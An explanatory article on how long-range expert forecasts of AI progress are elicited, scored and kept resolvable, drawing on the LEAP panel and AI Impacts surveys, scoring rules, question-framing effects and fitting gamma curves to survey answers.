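# Eliciting long-range expert forecasts of AI progress and separating them from short-run noise

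## What long-range AI forecasts are and what can distort them

A long-range AI forecast is a probability that AI systems will have a stated capability by a stated date about five years or more away. The time between making the forecast and that date is the forecast horizon. For most of the field's history, the forecasters were AI researchers answering surveys. More recently, economists, policy analysts and people with strong forecasting records have joined them. Policymakers and funders use these forecasts to judge how much time they have to prepare. The forecasts have shifted a great deal in the past few years, mostly toward earlier dates, and it is often hard to tell whether a given shift reflects something people learned about AI.

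### One milestone as a curve

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) contains a good example of a long-range AI forecast. The institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people selected for high accuracy in earlier, mostly geopolitical, forecasting tournaments. In April and May 2026 it asked them about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. The event to forecast was that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that such a system exists.

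The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening. Assuming it does, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 0.8 gives overall chances of 20%, 40% and 60%.

| By | Chance, if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The last column is a curve of cumulative probability. It can only rise, and it stops at 80% because the remaining 20% belongs to futures in which the panel never agrees this century. (The multiplication is a shortcut. Each input is a median over many people, and a product of medians need not equal the median of the products.)

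A quantile is the date, or value, that the outcome has a stated chance of falling at or below. In the middle column, 2039 is the 25% quantile and 2050 is the 50% quantile, also called the median. "Median" has two uses in this field. The "median expert" is the one whose answer is in the middle when all the answers are ranked, while a median date belongs to a single curve. The 2050 in the institute's heading is the median of a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of one event given that another happens. The overall curve doesn't reach 50% until somewhere between 2050 and 2065, about 2057 or 2058 on a straight line between the two points, so 2050 is about seven years too early as the year by which experts think AGI is more likely than not.

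In the same survey, the panelists also forecast the METR time horizon for the end of 2026, only eight months away. This measure, named after the organisation that produces it, is the length of task that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would take. It is unrelated to the forecast horizon.

### From single polls to standing panels

People have been polling AI researchers about long-range AI progress for half a century. Donald Michie published a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists in 1973. At a Dartmouth conference in 2006, 123 participants voted on when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and 41% chose "more than 50 years" while another 41% chose "never".

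Those votes were multiple choice, whereas Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked for probabilities in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. In 2012 and 2013 they wrote to 549 people in four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two conferences on general AI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and asked for the years by which the probability of its existing would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The median answers from the 170 people who replied were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

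That survey already shows many of the problems that worry later surveyors. The mean year for the 50% mark was 2081, four decades after the median, because respondents could pick any year up to 5000, so extreme answers could only be late ones. For the 90% mark, 28 people ticked "never", and Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of the averages, which makes the 2075 figure earlier than it would be with all replies included. Some people declined to take part, including Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for his criticism of AI, who told them the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom also contacted 28 non-respondents again to see whether they expected later dates, but only three answered, too few to tell. They said they aimed to "gauge the perception" of the field and did not claim to offer well-founded predictions.

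AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, adopted the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) but defined it more strictly, as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the number of respondents in each survey round. The dates for a 50% chance of HLMI come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account of the latest round. AI Impacts fielded that round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026.

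| Survey year | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

Long-range forecasts also come from formats other than surveys. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which, as Hadshar recounts, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months on four stages of forecasting and argument, with incentives both to be accurate and to persuade. Public platforms such as Metaculus let anyone post a forecast and change it at any time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, reports that estimates of when AGI will arrive, using Metaculus-style criteria, have gone from about fifty years away to about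 five. Some analysts also try to infer expectations from market prices. LEAP, which began in June 2025, adds repeated surveys of the same people, who answer new questions every month and some old ones every year.

### Why a forecast changes

Between 2016 and 2024, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the AI Impacts surveys moved 19 years earlier. A shift like this can have four causes, and only one of them provides new information about AI.

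New evidence is the one influence that should change a forecast. When LEAP's spring 2026 survey opened, the best measured METR time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. A panelist who had answered in April now had a good reason to raise their year-end forecast. It is much harder to say how far the same result should shift anyone's forecast of when AGI will arrive.

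Forecasts change as time passes, even when nobody learns anything surprising. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) describes the HLMI timeline as about eight years shorter than in 2016. Two of those years come from the forecast date moving from 2061 to 2059, and the other six from the survey being taken six years later. Time can also push a forecast date later. Suppose 2039 passes without AGI. The forecaster must then remove the 20% that the overall AGI curve above placed before 2039 and rescale the rest. The new median is the date T at which (F(T) − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.5, where F is the old curve. That gives F(T) = 0.60, so the median moves from about 2057 to 2065, although the forecaster's view of AI has not changed.

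A change in the question or in the respondents can have a much larger effect than both of these. In the 2024 round, the researchers' 50% date was 2042 for HLMI but 2098 for the automation of every occupation. The gap is puzzling because a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people would seem able to do every job, and Portfolio notes that those who ran the survey could not fully explain it. Even when the definition is held fixed, framing can move estimates by ten to fifteen years, according to Sarma and colleagues.

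Changes in who responds may explain part of the largest jump in the series, which came between 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, puts that jump at 13 years. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in the fourteen months between the two rounds, so respondents had good reason to change their forecasts. But AI Impacts had also expanded its invitations from authors at two publication venues to authors at six, and the published totals alone can't separate the two effects. Even a fixed sampling rule wouldn't fully solve this problem, because the leading AI companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names, so their researchers have probably been dropping out of the sample. The usual remedy is a matched panel, which keeps only the people who answered the same question in both rounds. LEAP had 264 such experts and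 superforecasters for one question by May 2026.

The rest is noise, variation that carries no information about the outcome. Some of it comes from sampling chance. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, about 163 people gave a year for the 50% mark, and their answers had a standard deviation of 153 years. The standard error of the mean is therefore 153 / √163, or roughly 12 years, so a second sample of similar people could easily have moved the mean by a decade. Medians are steadier, which is one reason most surveyors report them, though even the medians of the four groups ranged from 2040 to 2050. Noise also includes the effects of mood, as when a panelist's forecast shifts in the week of an impressive product launch and drifts back a month later.

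Hype makes the sorting harder. The word here means public claims by people with an interest in being believed: executives raising money, for instance, or critics with a reputation staked on failure. Such claims rarely come with a probability or a rule for settling them, and their authors usually pay no fixed penalty for being wrong. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, set the statements of AI company leaders, who predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, against the answers of LEAP's experts. Asked what share of panelists would say at the end of 2030 that progress had been "rapid", the experts answered 23% on average. (The original report called this a 23% chance of rapid progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute later corrected it.)

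Company leaders have an interest in being believed, but that doesn't make their claims false. They see unreleased models, and Sarma and colleagues count them among the credible forecasters. However, one statement can mix private evidence with salesmanship, and a panelist who hears ten people repeat it may count it ten times. If the panel's dates then move, part of the change is evidence and part is noise, and readers can't tell from the dates alone how much is due to each.

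### How to score a forecast

A scoring rule turns a forecast and its known outcome into a number. For the three rules below, a lower number is better.

The Brier score applies to events that either happen or don't. It equals (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

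The logarithmic score is −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The 70% forecast scores −ln(0.7) = 0.36 if the event happens and −ln(0.3) = 1.20 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score differs most from the Brier score at extreme probabilities. If one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens, their Brier scores are nearly the same, 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. The logarithmic score is therefore preferable when the difference between "very unlikely" and "practically impossible" matters.

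The quantile score, or pinball score, evaluates forecasts of dates and amounts. For a forecast q of the quantile at level τ and an outcome y, the score is τ(y − q) when y is at or above q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) when y is below q. For example, if a forecaster gives 2039 as the 25% quantile for a milestone and it arrives in 2045, the score is 0.25 × 6 = 1.5. If it arrives in 2033, an equally large miss, the score is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5. The score penalizes the early miss three times as heavily because the outcome should fall below a 25% quantile only one time in four.

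All three are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters expect to score best by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance of happening, reporting 70% gives an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% worsens the expected score to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Murphy and colleagues use the Brier score for LEAP's probability questions and the pinball score for its quantile questions.

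Forecasters need both calibration and sharpness to score well. Forecasts are calibrated when stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. They are sharp when probabilities are close to 0% or 100%, or when ranges for dates are narrow. Suppose ten of twenty events happen. A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. Another gives a 90% chance to ten events, of which nine happen, and a 10% chance to the other ten, of which one happens. This forecaster is equally well calibrated but has much sharper forecasts and therefore a better score, 0.09.

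### The forecasts that nobody can check yet

Each of these formulas needs an outcome, and measuring calibration takes many. LEAP's question about the METR time horizon resolves at the end of 2026, but its question about AGI may stay open until 2100. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts for calibration among the field's main weaknesses, and Murphy and colleagues include it in their five challenges for such surveys.

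Waiting to see whether a single long-range forecast comes true provides little evidence of the forecaster's skill. Müller and Bostrom's median respondent gave a 10% chance that a machine able to do most human professions would exist by 2022. No such machine existed in 2022, so that forecast, made about ten years ahead, has a Brier score of 0.01. A respondent who had said 1% would score 0.0001, and one who had said 30% would score 0.09. The 1% forecast scores best, but all three respondents would have considered this outcome likely, so it is very weak evidence of which of them understood AI best. Each definition of a milestone like AGI provides only one outcome to score, however many people forecast it.

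Murphy and colleagues suggest getting around this by finding the people who are most accurate on questions that resolve soon and looking at their forecasts on distant ones. That works only if skill at predicting next year's benchmark scores carries over to predicting events decades away, and the record is still too short to show whether it does.

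## Writing questions that can still be settled years later

People can score a forecast about 2035 only if they can agree in 2035 on what happened. Question writers try to secure that agreement with resolution criteria, which specify in advance how to settle the question and from what source. The criteria have to outlast the products and tests that exist when they are written, which is difficult in AI.

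Two people could look at the same AI systems in 2035 and disagree about whether the answer to "Will AI be able to do a software engineer's job by 2035?" was yes. Yet the question looks clear enough that most people could give it a probability without asking for details.

### From a vague question to a rule

The writer first has to choose a capability and, most importantly, decide whether to ask what AI could do or what people actually use it for. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that by 2034 AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and a 50% chance that it will then take less than ten years until AI actually does half of those jobs. If asked when AI would "do" knowledge work, he could give either of two answers, roughly a decade apart. For the software question, "be able to" suggests capability. But a job is still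 too vague to test, so the writer might ask about software projects of the kind that clients pay freelancers to complete.

The question writer next sets the threshold, which covers how many projects, how well, and at what cost. LEAP's definition of AGI, which refers to a 90th-percentile professional, puts a number on each of these. Cybernews, an online publication, used a much looser definition when it polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian press account, Cybernews described AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, and 22.3% of the researchers answered that AGI already exists. LEAP's median expert gives a 20% chance that the panel will recognise AGI by 2039. Different people answered the two surveys, and 103 is a small sample,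 so the definitions may not explain the whole difference. But if researchers can't agree on whether a milestone has already been reached, they are unlikely to be able to settle a forecast about it later.

A precise threshold is no use if nobody can observe whether AI has crossed it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes forecasts for what it calls an Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as an AI that the leading AI company values so highly for coding that it would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using the AI. This definition is close to what people want to know and works well as a concept in a model, but it would be a poor resolution criterion. No company has to make that choice, so somebody would have to guess what the company would have done.

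The writer must then name the source that will settle the question, including the version of the test, who runs it and which figure counts if there are several. The writer must also decide how the question resolves if the source disappears, and that decision affects forecasts from the first day. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that AI will be good enough to pass some test by 2035. She also thinks the organisation behind the test might close it before anyone records a pass. She puts the chance of this at 50% if AI becomes good enough, since a test that is about to become too easy isn't worth maintaining, and at 10% if it doesn't.

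| | Test survives | Test closes |
|---|---|---|
| AI is good enough | 30% | 30% |
| AI isn't good enough | 36% | 4% |

If closure cancels the question, her honest answer is the chance of a pass given that the test survives, 30 / (30 + 36), or 45%. If closure counts as a "no", her honest answer is 30%. Neither answer gives the writer the 60% they wanted to learn. Cancelling here mostly removes the futures in which AI advanced quickly, so it is not a neutral choice. It is better to name a replacement source in advance and to cancel only if that source also fails.

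Finally, the writer should test the wording on people who didn't help draft it. The writer can ask them to restate in their own words what they are estimating, then give them a few invented outcomes ("it is 2035, and a system completed 85% of the projects but needed help with a third of them") and see if they all settle the question the same way. This doesn't take many readers. If one reader in five would misunderstand a question, a group of five has a 67% chance of including at least one who does (1 − 0.8⁵), and a group of ten has an 89% chance.

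Reading tests won't catch every effect of wording, because people can understand two questions and still answer them inconsistently. To detect this, surveyors have to give different wordings to randomly chosen groups. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes such a check on its questions about human extinction and similarly bad outcomes. Across four versions in 2023, the median answer was 5% for three and 10% for the other. The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger difference in a 2023 survey about human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% among respondents who answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million among those who answered in the form "1 in X" and were shown examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning.

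### Which targets last

Long-range questions about AI mostly use one of five kinds of target. The kinds that are easiest to settle today tend to become obsolete soonest.

| Target | How long it stays usable | How close it is to what people want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Perhaps one or two years | Distant: one kind of task under test conditions |
| METR time horizon | Until AI outgrows the longest tasks in the test | Closer: tasks measured in human working time |
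| Economic indicator | Decades | Close for effects on the economy, distant for capability |
| Broad definition of AGI | Indefinitely, if somebody can judge it | Very close |
| Vote of a panel | As long as somebody maintains the panel | Close, but mixed with the panel's opinions |

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with an automatic way of marking answers. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems taken from real software projects, and a model solves one by changing the code so that a set of tests passes. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of it and gave up on it as a measure of coding ability, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had tests that rejected correct solutions.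 It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

A question about when a model will score 95% on such a benchmark would still have a definite answer, but the date would provide little evidence about programming ability. An excellent programmer with no knowledge of the original fixes might never reach that score, because the faulty tests would reject some of their correct work, while a model that had memorised the fixes might reach it easily.

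FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. When Epoch released Tier 4, the hardest level, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers, Epoch published a corrected version with 43 problems, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Three months later GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the new version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). A question written at launch about scores in 2030 would have needed a rule for handling the new version, and within fourteen months scores had almost no room left to rise.

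The METR time horizon looks more durable because it has no maximum score, so it can keep rising from a day to a week or a month. However, METR needs tasks of that length to measure it. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and one model has already reached that limit at 50% success. METR also changes its methods, and a correction in March 2026 lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. A question about a 40-hour horizon therefore has to specify the success rate, whether later corrections count, and how the question resolves if METR lacks suitable tasks.

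Economic indicators avoid most of this, since statistical offices maintain some series for generations. LEAP asks what share of American working hours generative AI will assist in 2030, and Portfolio reports forecasts of 18% from the experts and 10% from the public. Such a figure can be very useful to a labour ministry, but it measures adoption. A low value in 2030 could mean that AI was weak or that companies were slow to adopt it, and only the first explanation bears on a forecast of capability.

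When no suitable number exists to settle a question, the best choice may be a broad definition judged by a panel. LEAP settles its AGI question this way. Because that question stays open until 2100, most of the eventual voters won't be current panel members, so the rule for choosing them becomes part of the resolution criteria.

### All tasks by 2042, all occupations by 2098

In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the 50% dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor were 56 years apart, although the two definitions are very similar. HLMI requires unaided AI to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor requires that, for any occupation, people could build machines to do the work better and more cheaply than human workers.

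The order of the dates is even stranger than the size of the gap. If an occupation is just a set of tasks, full automation can't arrive after HLMI, so its 50% date should be 2042 or earlier. Both definitions are about what is feasible, so slow adoption by employers shouldn't affect either date.

The gap recurs across surveys. It was 69 years in 2023 and about 105 in 2022. In the first round, in 2016, HLMI was forecast to be 45 years away, while *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives a median answer of 100 years for a 50% chance of full automation. AI Impacts asks some participants about HLMI and others about full automation, so no participant has to notice or resolve the conflict.

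Grace and colleagues, who analysed the 2023 round, offer several possible explanations. One is that respondents may not think of an occupation as a list of tasks. For example, a person might believe that a machine could do each of a head teacher's tasks but still doubt that it could be a head teacher.

Another is that only the HLMI questions told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. That could push the occupation date later, but a 56-year delay would require a very pessimistic view of the future. Suppose respondents would give HLMI an 85% chance by 2098 if science continues, and that a disruption would prevent it altogether. To bring 85% down to 50%, the chance of such a disruption would have to be 1 − 0.50/0.85, or 41%.

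The most worrying explanation for question writers is the order of the questions. People gave dates for several particular occupations before they gave one for all occupations. Thinking about specific jobs may have reminded them of difficulties that the phrase "every task" didn't bring to mind. If so, the HLMI date depends partly on how abstract the question is.

AI Impacts could separate these explanations by randomly dividing the people who answer the occupation question into four groups. Only half would see the assumption about science, and within each half, some would answer about particular jobs before the occupation question and others after it. If neither change affected the forecast date much, the difference between tasks and occupations would be the most likely cause.

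For the 2023 data, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers to the two questions. It gives a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That range is a fairer summary than the HLMI date alone, but it doesn't explain why the answers differ. Neither definition names a test or a judge, so the survey offers no way to settle whether a claim in 2042 that HLMI had arrived was correct.

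### When a share of votes became a probability

LEAP's designers did specify who would settle their most general question about AI progress, but this created another problem. Murphy and colleagues described three scenarios for the end of 2030. Under "slow progress", AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can make coffee and load the dishwasher in some homes. Under "rapid progress", AI outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. "Moderate progress" lies in between. Respondents forecast what percentage of LEAP panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened.

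The experts' average answers, 23% for "rapid" and 28% for "slow", first appeared in the institute's report as probabilities of the scenarios themselves.

To see the mistake, imagine two forecasters who both answer 25% for "rapid" but disagree about its chance of being the panel's leading choice. Ana is certain that 25% of the panel will choose "rapid", 45% "moderate" and 30% "slow", so she gives "rapid" no chance of leading. Ben sees a 25% chance of changes so dramatic that the whole panel chooses "rapid", and a 75% chance that nobody does. If the organisers score answers by their squared distance from the true share, Ben does best by reporting the average share he expects, which is 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 0% = 25%.

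More generally, let p be a forecaster's chance of rapid progress, a the share of the panel who would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid, and b the share who would choose it if progress were not. The expected share is s = pa + (1 − p)b, so p = (s − b) / (a − b). The table shows the p implied by an answer of 23% under some invented values of a and b.

| Choose "rapid" if it happens (a) | Choose "rapid" if it doesn't (b) | Implied chance of rapid progress (p) |
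|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 60% | 10% | 26% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 80% | 20% | 5% |

The institute's original wording is correct only if the panel never makes a mistake, as in the first row, or if its mistakes happen to cancel out.

Yarrow Bouchard, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the problem in November 2025 and compared it to mistaking a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the votes for a 55% chance of winning. A pseudonymous writer called titotal then worked through the argument in detail and took it to the institute. Titotal was more concerned that respondents had probably also made the mistake in the report. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly description of the scenarios, with no reminder at the end of what to estimate. One superforecaster on the panel said he had misread it. The institute had already dropped another question, about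 students' use of AI, from its analysis because so many people misunderstood it.

Bouchard also objected that "slow progress" already includes some impressive abilities and that respondents had no slower option, which might have led them to regard those abilities as the minimum to expect. A researcher at the institute replied that "best matching" covers slower outcomes too, and that some people had complained that the slow scenario had already happened. This reply answers the point about missing options, but it also suggests that panelists interpret the scenarios differently, in which case a vote in 2030 wouldn't mean much.

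The institute defended the vote by arguing that nobody can score a personal opinion about which scenario came true. Its researcher Ezra Karger gave the example of a stubborn panelist who will say "rapid" whatever happens but can still give a useful forecast of what everyone else will say. He also argued that the error had little effect on the report's results because several pieces of evidence supported each main finding. Titotal accepted that this one question didn't undermine the rest, but replied that a single answer can't separate what a person thinks about AI from what they think about the panel.

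The institute agreed to change the text, and by early December 2025 it had corrected both the report and *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel. The correction can't fix the answers already collected, because nobody knows how many respondents gave a share and how many gave a probability.

Karger's argument is a good reason to let a panel settle the question, but it doesn't require asking for a share of the votes. The institute could have asked for the probability that "rapid" would get more votes than either alternative. Ana would have said 0% and Ben 25%, and the institute could still have scored their answers. The AGI question of spring 2026 has this better form, since forecasters give the probability that more than half of the panelists will agree. As a further improvement, Titotal suggested also asking people for their own probability of each scenario. Nobody could score those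 answers, but readers could see how far people's views of AI differ from their views of the panel.

### The software question, rewritten

The question about software engineers can now take a form that somebody could settle in 2035:

> What is the probability that an AI system will pass the following test by the end of 2035? Each January from 2027, the organiser draws 400 projects at random from those that freelance developers completed in 8 to 40 hours during the previous year, on whichever online marketplace had the highest revenue. The organiser gives them to the commercially available AI system it expects to do best. The system works without human help and may cost no more than the freelancer did. Professional developers judge the AI's and the freelancer's work against the client's written requirements, without knowing which is which. If they reject the freelancer's work, the organiser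 replaces the project. The system passes if they accept its work on at least 360 of the 400 projects. If the organiser stops running the test, a university named in advance takes over. If nobody runs it for two years in a row, five software engineers, also named in advance along with their substitutes, decide by majority whether any system could have passed. If they can't meet, the organiser cancels the question. Whether companies use AI for this work doesn't affect the answer.

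New projects every year keep models from memorising the answers, and they change as programmers' work changes. Checking the freelancer's version guards against the kind of fault OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. The number of projects matters because the test is repeated each year for nine years, and each repeat is another chance to pass by luck. Suppose progress stalled at a true success rate of 85%. With 100 projects and a pass mark of 90, the system would have about a 10% chance of passing by luck each year, and a 61% chance of at least one such pass in nine years (1 − 0.9⁹). With 400 projects and a pass mark of 360, the nine-year chance is below 3%.

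This version costs money every January, and it leaves out much of an engineer's job, such as deciding what to build or maintaining the same system for years. An organiser who cares about those parts could also ask a random half of the panel the original, vague question. A large difference between the two sets of answers would suggest that forecasts about the test shouldn't be read as forecasts about the profession.

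## Turning an expert's judgement into a distribution over dates

A single date is the easiest forecast to ask an expert for, but it leaves out how unsure the expert is. In LEAP's first three surveys, Murphy and colleagues found that people's uncertainty about their own forecasts accounted for 49% of the total variation in experts' answers, and disagreement between people for the other 51%. To capture this uncertainty, surveyors ask each expert for a few points on a curve of cumulative probability and draw the rest of the curve themselves. The way they ask can move the headline date by decades, while the way they draw the curve has a large effect at its ends and a smaller one in the middle.

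### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

Surveyors can fix the years and ask for probabilities ("How likely is it that this will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years?"). Or they can fix the probabilities and ask for years, which gives them quantiles ("In how many years will there be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance?"). Someone with a settled belief should give answers that fit the same distribution either way.

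AI researchers give different forecasts depending on the question format. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues randomly assigned half of the respondents to the fixed-years format and half to the fixed-probabilities format, and kept each person in one format throughout to limit confusion. The two groups should therefore have held much the same views about AI, but the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 34 years away in the fixed-years group and 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities group.

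Those two figures come from fitted curves, but the gap is just as wide in the raw answers. Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the survey for AI Impacts, gives the median answers to each question:

| Years after the survey | Chance of HLMI, fixed-years group | Chance of HLMI, fixed-probabilities group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | |
| 20 | 30% | 50% |
| 40 | 50% | |
| 50 | | 90% |

Asking about fixed years also produced later dates for particular jobs. For retail sales, the median person in the fixed-years group gave a 50% chance that machines could do the job by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities group, about 85% of people put their 50% date in 2043 or earlier. Fixed years led to later dates in the 2016 and 2022 rounds too.

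A surveyor who moved everyone from fixed years to fixed probabilities would therefore bring the HLMI date forward by 17 years without anybody changing their mind. That is more than the 13 years by which the combined date moved between 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts keeps its rounds comparable by using both formats each time and weighting them equally. Grace and colleagues also tested the 2022–2023 change within the fixed-probabilities group alone, where it was far larger than chance would explain. The format therefore doesn't explain the change, but it does make the date itself hard to interpret, because the published 2047 combines very different answers from two groups. The same problem affects *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which combines both formats into a 50% date of 2060 from a 2019 survey of 289 researchers. The 2042 date from the 2024 round presumably combines them too, since AI Impacts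 says its questions are almost identical across rounds.

Grace and colleagues say that they don't know which format is more accurate. The fixed-years format gives later dates, and this can't be explained by unsure people spreading their probability evenly over the periods the surveyor offers. The years 10, 20 and 40 create four periods, so an even spread would give 25%, 50% and 75% by those years. The median answers were well below that, at 10%, 30% and 50%, so even spreading would have made the dates earlier. The fixed-probabilities format may instead lead people to give dates that are too early. It asks for the years that correspond to a small chance, an even chance and a high chance, and a person who starts with the small chance may not move far enough from that year when choosing the others. AI Impacts could test this by asking a random half of the group for the 90% date first.

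### Quantiles, bins and impossible answers

Evidence from outside AI gives some reason to prefer quantiles. For *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues recruited 1,147 people online to make forecasts in five surveys. One question asked for the dollar's closing value in rubles on May 31, 2024. In the quantile format, people gave five values, which they thought the dollar had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of closing at or below. In the probability format, they divided 100% among five bins, which were below 80 rubles, three five-ruble ranges from 80 to 95, and 95 or more. The bins correspond to the periods between fixed years in an AI survey.

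The researchers mainly wanted to know which format better distinguished good forecasters from bad ones. They measured how consistently the questions within a set of six ranked people, on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency. Quantile sets scored between 0.54 and 0.76, and probability sets between 0.06 and 0.56. People's accuracy in the first survey correlated with their accuracy in the last at 0.58 for quantiles and 0.26 for probabilities. Accuracy in the three surveys in between explained 66% of the variation in accuracy on the remaining questions for quantiles and 17% for probabilities.

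Part of the reason is how bin forecasts are scored. In simulations, Zhu and colleagues found that when the outcome was unusual, only poor forecasters who had put extreme probabilities on the wrong-looking bin could get a perfect score, so lucky overconfidence looked like skill. Quantile scores depend on how far the forecast was from the outcome.

An organiser who wants to find the most skilled people on a panel should probably use quantiles. But the study doesn't show that quantile answers are more accurate on average, or whether the 17 years or the 34 years is nearer the truth about HLMI. Its questions also resolved within months, and its participants weren't AI experts.

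Quantiles have a drawback, too. The abstract of *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* reports that errors and signs of confusion were more common in this format. Some participants entered five values that didn't rise, even though the value with a 75% chance of not being exceeded can't be lower than the one with a 25% chance. Some lists were in descending order, and others rose and then fell, as if the person had been trying to draw a bell curve.

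*Belief Elicitation with Multiple Point Predictions* (Eyting and Schmidt, 2020) suggests eliciting quantiles without mentioning probability, by asking for several estimates of the same quantity with different penalties for guessing too high and too low. For an AI milestone, the surveyor could tell a forecaster that she loses three dollars for every year the milestone arrives before her date and one dollar for every year it arrives after. These penalties are a form of the pinball score, so she does best by naming her 25% date. Reversing the penalties gives her 75% date, and equal penalties give her median. In a laboratory experiment, people who used this method answered faster and found the task easier than people who assigned probabilities to intervals, though neither method was better on every measure.

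### From three points to a curve

Three points are enough for some purposes, but they can't be compared directly across survey rounds, since "within 20 years" means by 2043 in one round and by 2044 in the next. A surveyor also needs a full curve for each person to combine the two formats. AI Impacts and many others therefore fit a curve to each person's answers.

The first step is to check that each expert's probabilities rise over time. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that 196 people, 7% of the sample, had given at least one set that fell, and they removed those answers. A rising set can still be wrong if the expert thinks the question is about separate periods. Such a person might answer 20%, 30% and 50% to mean that the event is certain by the last date. Grace and colleagues therefore also removed sets adding up to 100% when the same person had given a falling set elsewhere,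 which affected seven people. They corrected answers where people had typed "2033" but meant "10 years", and replaced "never" with 100 million years. It would be better to catch these mistakes during the survey, because an online form can flag a falling answer at once and let the person correct it, whereas an analyst can only delete it or guess what the person meant.

The surveyor then picks a family of curves. AI Impacts uses the gamma distribution, which suits waiting times because it excludes negative values. Its density at t years is proportional to t^(k − 1) × e^(−t/θ), where the shape k controls how slowly the curve rises at first and the scale θ stretches it along the time axis. To fit it, a computer tries values of k and θ until the curve passes as close as possible to the expert's points.

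An expert who gives the median fixed-probabilities answers in the table above sees a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. A gamma curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 fits these answers well, giving 10%, 50% and 88% at those dates. It also gives probabilities for other dates, such as 24% within 10 years and 81% within 40.

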